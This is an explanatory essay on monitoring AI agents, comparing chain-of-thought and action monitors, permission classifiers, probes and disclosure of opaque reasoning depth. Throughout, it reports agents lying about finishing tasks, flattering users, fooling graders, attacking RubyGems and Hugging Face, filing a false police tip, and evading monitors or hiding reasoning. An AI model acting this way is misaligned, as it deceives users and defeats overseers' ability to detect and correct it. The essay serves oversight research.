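Guan and colleagues score a monitor by multiplying two rates:

score = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of runs with the behaviour that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of other runs that it correctly leaves alone. A more common measure, F1, combines the share of bad runs caught with the share of alarms that are correct. F1 changes with how often the behaviour occurs, which makes it unsuitable for comparing models that misbehave at different rates:

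| Monitor | Runs with the behaviour | F1 | Product of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 99% of the time on both kinds of run | 50% | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| The same monitor | 0.1% | 0.17 | 0.98 |
| Raises an alarm every time | 90% | 0.95 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |

On this scale, Claude Code's classifier would score about 0.20 (0.30 × 0.68) on the actions it reviewed in Ji and colleagues' difficult test, slightly worse than the coin.

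### What the monitors gained

Guan and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor and gave it three views of the agents' work. The first contained only the chain of thought. The second contained only tool calls, their results and final answers, which is close to an envelope's trace. The third contained everything.

The monitor's scores were middling when it saw only the agents' actions and answers, and much higher when it saw only their chain of thought, however much effort the agents put into reasoning. It generally did best when it saw everything. Letting the monitor think for longer also helped more when it could read the agents' reasoning.

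Agents that wrote more were usually easier to monitor, but there were exceptions. In one set of tests, every tool failed or essential information was missing, and some agents claimed to have finished the task anyway. Monitors missed some of these lies, probably because a simple lie takes hardly any reasoning. Monitors were also bad at detecting when a model had sided with a user just to please them.

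All the monitors were OpenAI models, which may have made OpenAI's agents look easier to monitor than they would be for other monitors. The monitors also raised a fair number of false alarms in the tests of misbehaviour, though Guan and colleagues expect fewer on ordinary work. The agents were GPT-5 Thinking and models of the same age or older, so the results show how much seeing the reasoning helped in 2025, before models such as Astra.

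### Why a permission classifier can do better without the agent's prose

Anthropic's classifier got worse at judging overeager actions when it also received the agent's messages and tool results, while OpenAI's monitors improved when they received more information. Both results can be right because the classifier and the monitors detect different things.

A permission classifier must decide whether the user authorised an action. The relevant evidence is what the user wrote and what the action would do. If the agent honestly but mistakenly reasons that "clean up the PR" includes a force-push, reading that reasoning only makes the classifier more likely to approve the force-push.

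OpenAI's monitors have to work out what influenced an agent, or whether it cheated. When the office agent left a cheaper offer out of its advice to Omar, a monitor could not tell from the message or the user's words that the agent wanted to help Dana's firm, but it might be able to tell from the reasoning.

It also matters whether a monitor reads an agent's messages or its chain of thought. An agent writes its messages for a reader, and training rewards it for pleasing that reader. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish what its models write in their chain of thought, which gives them less reason to make it persuasive. Guan and colleagues report a few cases during training in which text in an agent's final response, seemingly designed to fool the model grading the work, also fooled their monitors. These cases support Anthropic's decision to keep the agent's messages away from its classifier,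 but they are weaker evidence about the chain of thought, which Anthropic's comparison didn't test separately.

A company with access to the reasoning can use both guards: a classifier that decides without reading the agent's prose, and a separate monitor that reads the reasoning. The monitor could stop an action or send it to a person, but it couldn't approve anything the classifier had blocked, so the agent couldn't get a blocked action through by arguing for it. The drawback is more false alarms. If the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and the monitor wrongly stopped 1%, together they could stop up to 1.4%.

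### How reliable is written reasoning now?

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) is a position paper whose contributors included researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and UK AISI. It gives two reasons why a model might reveal its plans in writing. The model has to use the text as working memory when a task is hard enough, and it may write its reasoning down out of habit on easier tasks.

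Monitoring is more dependable when a model needs to write out its reasoning than when it does so out of habit, since it can drop a habit without losing any ability. But Korbak and colleagues don't claim that this need guarantees successful monitoring. A model may write down the harmless parts of its reasoning and work out the incriminating part internally. Some harmful actions also need very little thought, as the nine-second deletion of PocketOS's database suggests.

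Fewer tasks now require written reasoning than in 2025. Astra's results on competition mathematics without written working show that some problems no longer require it. Monitoring on those problems therefore depends on models' habit of writing out their reasoning, which training can change. If developers reward only correct final answers, the text may drift away from ordinary English. If they reward reasoning for being short or inoffensive, models may leave out what a monitor needs. Even rewards for the final answer can affect the reasoning, because the same network writes both.

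OpenAI's evidence on ordinary training is fairly reassuring so far. Guan and colleagues followed two large training runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Monitorability rose at first and then mostly stayed level, apart from a dip midway through the Codex Max run. In a smaller experiment, they rewarded a model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Its monitorability fell sharply, mostly because it wrote much less. Developers are unlikely to do this on purpose, but rewarding brevity could have a similar effect.

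A model might also control what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes more than 13,000 tasks that pair an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. Thirteen models followed these instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often continued to break an instruction after noting in their reasoning that they were breaking it. Larger models had somewhat more control. Longer reasoning reduced control, and in one small open model it fell more than tenfold during training.

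These results suggest that deliberate concealment is difficult for the models OpenAI tested. But obeying an instruction about lowercase letters is only a proxy for hiding a plan, and OpenAI doesn't know why control is so low or whether it will stay that way. UK AISI's later tests of omission are closer to hiding a plan, and recent models have improved on them, so the trend is more worrying than OpenAI's scores suggest.

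The institute had predicted something like this in its May 2026 report, which drew partly on interviews with 25 experts and identified more than twenty ways oversight could deteriorate. In a summary by Taylor, the report's lead author, the chain of thought is currently the most informative evidence a monitor can have. Monitoring actions alone provides a minimum level of oversight, mainly for tasks where harmful actions are easy to recognise as harmful. The experts disagreed about whether action monitoring, combined with measures such as blocking and undoing suspicious actions, would be enough to prevent harm, and about whether latent reasoning would replace written reasoning.

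By December, Taylor and colleagues had found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". In one simulation, recent models evaded more often than earlier ones when the monitor could read only their actions. According to 凤凰网科技, the institute still considers monitoring useful but has found no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that researchers have a poor understanding of how well many monitoring techniques work.

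Written reasoning is still worth reading, and an alarming passage is a good reason to stop an agent. A chain of thought with nothing alarming in it is much weaker evidence of safety, and it becomes weaker as models learn to do more reasoning without writing it down.

### Choosing models that have to write

The Frontier Model Forum recommends that, all else being equal, developers prefer architectures that can't reason at length without writing the reasoning as text. This preference would last until researchers can learn as much from a model's internal numbers as from its written reasoning. The forum also suggests rejecting changes that make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read.

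Rejecting these designs means giving up whatever they would have offered, such as cheaper or better answers. Since "all else" is rarely equal, a company under competitive pressure can nearly always find a reason to make an exception. A more serious objection is that, if Astra's depth really is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, monitorability fell substantially without any radical change in architecture. Avoiding latent reasoning would prevent the worst loss of access, but it wouldn't preserve the access developers have now.

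Developers can also get more reasoning text out of existing model designs. OpenAI trained models whose initial training varied in scale by a factor of about 100, and found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can often nearly match a larger one that reasons briefly, while being easier to monitor. The smaller model uses more computing, though, and is slightly less capable than the larger one would be if it used the same amount of computing to reason for longer. OpenAI calls this a "monitorability tax". Answers may also take longer. OpenAI trained each model only once and compared their abilities in mathematics, science and programming, so the tax on long office tasks could be quite different. For the hardest work, smaller models may not be good enough.

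Another option is to question the agent afterwards. OpenAI kept the original reasoning in the model's context and asked questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" Monitors improved more when they could read the model's reasoning about the question than when they got only its answer. This method requires no extra work until someone has a reason to ask. But a company that rents a model usually gets only the answer, and a model that left something out the first time could do so again.

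### Disclosing how much a model could hide

Outsiders can't judge these trade-offs if they don't know what companies are building. In *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), Redwood Research asks companies to report how much unwritten reasoning their architectures allow, share their evidence on monitorability with outside experts, and publish a policy on how they trade monitorability against performance.

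Redwood proposes using opaque serial depth for the architecture report. The report would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes used only internally. Redwood includes prototypes partly because it is easier to abandon a design early. An outside evaluator could check the report without seeing the design, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements.

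Companies would still reveal some intellectual property, and competitors could infer from a sudden rise in depth which approach had worked. Redwood Research accepts this disclosure because it thinks the public has a strong interest in the information.

The main weakness of depth as a measure is that it shows how much hidden reasoning a model has room for, not how much it does, so two models of equal depth could differ greatly in what they leave out of their text. Depth also barely rises when agents share parts of their internal memory directly, though this could let them communicate without readable messages. Redwood therefore suggests a second measure, which compares a model's ability without written reasoning to its overall ability. If a new design raises ability without written reasoning much more than past progress would predict, it probably makes unwritten reasoning easier.

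Disclosure doesn't give anyone access to the reasoning. A customer who learned that a new model was five times as deep as the old one would have grounds to give it fewer permissions, but still wouldn't know why it chose a particular action.

### Reading the network's internal numbers

Overseers could also bypass the text by using probes, the small classifiers that OpenAI already runs on its models' internal numbers. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, trained probes to recognise harmful prompts. They ran each prompt through Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model, and took the 4,096 numbers in its final layer at the last token. They then trained the probe on these numbers and a label marking each prompt as harmful or harmless.

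The probe had 12.6 million parameters, about 0.16% as many as the model, and ran in under a millisecond. On the AEGIS 2.0 benchmark, it reached an F1 of 83.5% and beat three guard models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each. On BeaverTails, it reached 82.7% and scored below four of the six guard models compared. It missed about 19% of the harmful items on each benchmark.

Probes therefore take little computation, and developers have begun to use simple ones in products. But detecting a harmful prompt is easier than detecting a harmful purpose. A request for bomb-making instructions is obviously harmful, and researchers have many labelled examples. To train a probe that recognises when an office agent is secretly favouring a supplier, a company would need reliably labelled examples of agents doing that. It could instruct a model to favour a supplier, but the model's internal numbers might look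 different when it does so unprompted. Khatri and colleagues tested one small model and haven't yet studied attempts to fool the probe.

A natural-language autoencoder is designed to give overseers more detail than a yes-or-no answer. One model turns the original model's internal numbers into a written description, and another tries to reconstruct the numbers from that description. Training rewards a close match, which encourages descriptions that preserve the information in the numbers. If this worked well, a person could read an account of reasoning that the original model never wrote down.

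However, a close match doesn't prove that the description means what it appears to mean. The two models could learn to use certain words as a code, or the description could include a plausible detail that isn't in the numbers. Researchers would have to check descriptions against facts they already know about the model. Describing many layers and tokens also takes extra computing, so a developer would probably examine only selected moments.

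Customers who rent a model would have to rely on the developer to run either method and share the results. Taylor calls these methods a promising backstop that isn't mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere, and the Frontier Model Forum also concludes that they can't yet replace written reasoning.

### Making intermediate results cross the boundary

A customer can regain some visibility without the developer's help by splitting the work across separate model calls. Suppose Omar wants advice on renewing the contract with Dana's firm. One call reads the offers and returns a table with each supplier's name and price. Ordinary software checks that every offer the agent opened appears in the table. A second call, perhaps to a different company's model, writes the recommendation and has to explain why it passed over any cheaper offer. If Dana's firm charges £40,000 and a competitor charges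 £20,000, the guard receives both figures before Omar gets the advice.

Dividing a task into separate calls costs more, because the same material crosses the interface repeatedly, as Wang's analysis predicts. The work may also get worse. The first call might leave out a warranty that would have justified the higher price, because the prompt didn't say that warranties mattered. Many tasks are also hard to divide. For example, a programmer who asks an agent to find a bug can't list the intermediate results in advance.

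The strongest objection to splitting is that each call still contains hidden reasoning. If the second call outputs a statement that the competitor seems unreliable, the guard can check the supporting facts but not whether that was the real reason. Splitting also has a limited effect on models with latent reasoning. Dividing 1,000 latent steps into ten calls, with readable text between them, would reduce the opaque serial depth of the 60-layer example from 5.16 million to 516,000, still about 30 times the highest figure for open chain-of-thought models. Splitting works best when the intermediate results are facts that ordinary software can check.

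### Who is responsible for an action nobody can explain?

Access to a model's reasoning matters after an incident as well as before it. In *Suspicious Minds*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI that can't be monitored undermines accountability, and that companies must not make AI more capable if doing so makes it harder to scrutinise. Their examples include an attack by OpenAI agents on the software service RubyGems, which outside researchers discovered months later, and a false tip that Anthropic agents submitted to a real police department.

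The reasons behind the false tip could matter. An agent might send one because it believes the police department is simulated, because an attacker has planted an instruction, or because it wants to mislead the police. The police would receive the same message in each case, but the first reason would point to whoever designed the test, the second to the attacker and whoever left the agent exposed, and the third to the developer's training. METR could conclude that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about the scorer because it had their written reasoning. With only a record of their actions, METR might naturally have guessed that they were trying to steal the solutions.

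Responsibility doesn't always depend on reasons, though. Under strict liability, a company must pay for certain kinds of harm even if nobody proves it was at fault. If a legislature applied that rule to AI agents, victims would get compensation whether or not the reasoning was readable. Without readable reasoning, it would still be harder to divide the cost between a developer and its customer, or to work out how to prevent the next incident.

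Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues more broadly that people can't contain or control what they can't see. This goes too far for containment, because flawless hard limits work whether or not anyone reads the agent's reasoning. But someone has to notice when a limit has failed, and the months between the RubyGems attack and its discovery suggest that companies are not yet good at this.

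### The case for giving up some readability

Some of the strongest advocates of preserving written reasoning also describe when it would be right to sacrifice part of it. Their main example is process supervision, in which developers reward a model for the steps of its reasoning as well as the final answer. This may teach the model to reason more safely, and it could help people supervise tasks whose results are hard to check. But it also rewards the model for writing what its trainers like to read.

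Korbak and colleagues suggest that if process supervision dramatically improved a model's alignment and made it only slightly harder to monitor, developers might reasonably accept the trade. A commitment to keep the chain of thought exactly as it is could rule out a better safety method. They call such large gains plausible but "far from clear". The Frontier Model Forum also says process supervision may turn out to be the correct approach even if it makes reasoning less readable.

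This argument supports accepting models with less readable reasoning if they are safer, but it doesn't automatically extend to models that are only more capable. Accepting those requires showing that the extra ability is valuable and that other controls can manage the risk. That case is more convincing for an agent that summarises public documents than for one with a company's passwords. Redwood doesn't reject such trades outright, but it wants companies to say in advance how they will make them.

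Even the safety argument has a practical difficulty, because developers have to test whether a new training method has improved a model's alignment, and models increasingly recognise tests. Reading the chain of thought is currently one of the best ways to find out whether a model behaved well because it had noticed the test. A method that makes the reasoning less readable therefore makes it harder to verify the improvement meant to justify the method. Korbak and colleagues mention a precaution that would help, which is to go back to an earlier version of the model if monitorability falls during training.
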